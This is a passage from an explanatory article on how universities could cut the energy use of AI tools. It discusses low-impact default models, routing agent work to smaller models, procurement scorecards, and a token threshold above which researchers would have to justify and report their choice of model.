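Changing the default affects people who never think about which model to use. The Exeter researchers recommend that universities measure the impact of AI use and show it to staff, make low-impact options the default, include AI in existing ethics and procurement rules, and make one group clearly responsible. Cohen recalls that previously, when academics worried about the footprint of their servers at all, they tended to offset it with measures such as solar panels on campus buildings.

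A good default is to start chats and batch jobs on a small or mid-tier model with reasoning off, and let users change either setting without asking permission. The university can test common tasks such as transcription or formatting references once and publish the error rates, so individual researchers don't have to repeat the tests. Shared testing is less useful for abstract screening, because each review has its own criteria.

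The greatest saving would come from agents, since ten heavy agent users can use more computing than a thousand people who chat. The institution could set agent software to send searches and file reading to a small model and keep the frontier model for planning and difficult code.

Defaults can also cause problems. The Exeter researchers count locally hosted systems among the low-impact options, but a campus server that sits idle most of the day may use more energy than a commercial service. A default model that nobody has reviewed for a year may be worse and less efficient than newer models. Staff who don't notice that the software has given them a weaker model may publish its mistakes, so the interface should show the model's name.

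Institutions, unlike individuals, can refuse to buy. Cohen suggests that universities demand an "ecological scorecard" for every model. One university probably can't make Anthropic publish its energy use per token, but a national purchasing group might.

### A duty to justify and report

A reporting requirement is the version closest to what Schwartz and colleagues proposed. It leaves researchers free to use a frontier model and gives others the information to judge that choice. CVPR has shown that a large conference can make a short reporting form mandatory. According to CVPR, its programme committee released a report on the results on 28 October.

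The conference kept the forms from reviewers so that authors could be honest, but this also means reviewers can't reward efficiency, which Schwartz and colleagues wanted them to do. CVPR gives its efficiency awards separately. Research that only uses AI faces a similar tension. The European Commission notes that readers may rate a text lower when its author discloses help from AI, and asks organisations to make disclosure safe.

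Applicants who must justify their choice of model can easily end up copying a stock sentence from one another. The requirement works better if they must give evidence, such as the error rate of the next smaller model on the same checked sample. Collecting that evidence is too much to ask for a few chats, so the requirement should apply only above a threshold. A billion tokens per project would be a sensible starting point. With a working cache, that many tokens use about 50 to 70 kWh, which emits 17 to 24 kg of CO₂e on the average US grid. The screening job, at 13 million tokens, would be exempt, and so would years of ordinary chat. Someone using tokens at Hausfather's rate would reach the threshold in two and a half weeks.

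Most agent tools already log their token use, so software could make the report nearly automatic. In July 2026, a project at Erasmus University Rotterdam began developing tools to help researchers assess, reduce and document the impact of generative AI, according to the university's *New KIN-funded project develops tools to assess the environmental impact*.

Even a full justification can be short. A team that coded a large archive with a frontier model might report that it set a pass mark beforehand of 90 out of 100 relevant passages in a checked sample, that GPT-6 Luna found 85 and Claude Fable 5.2 found 96, and that the job used 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 85 kWh. Readers can then see why the team needed the larger model, and can disagree with the pass mark.
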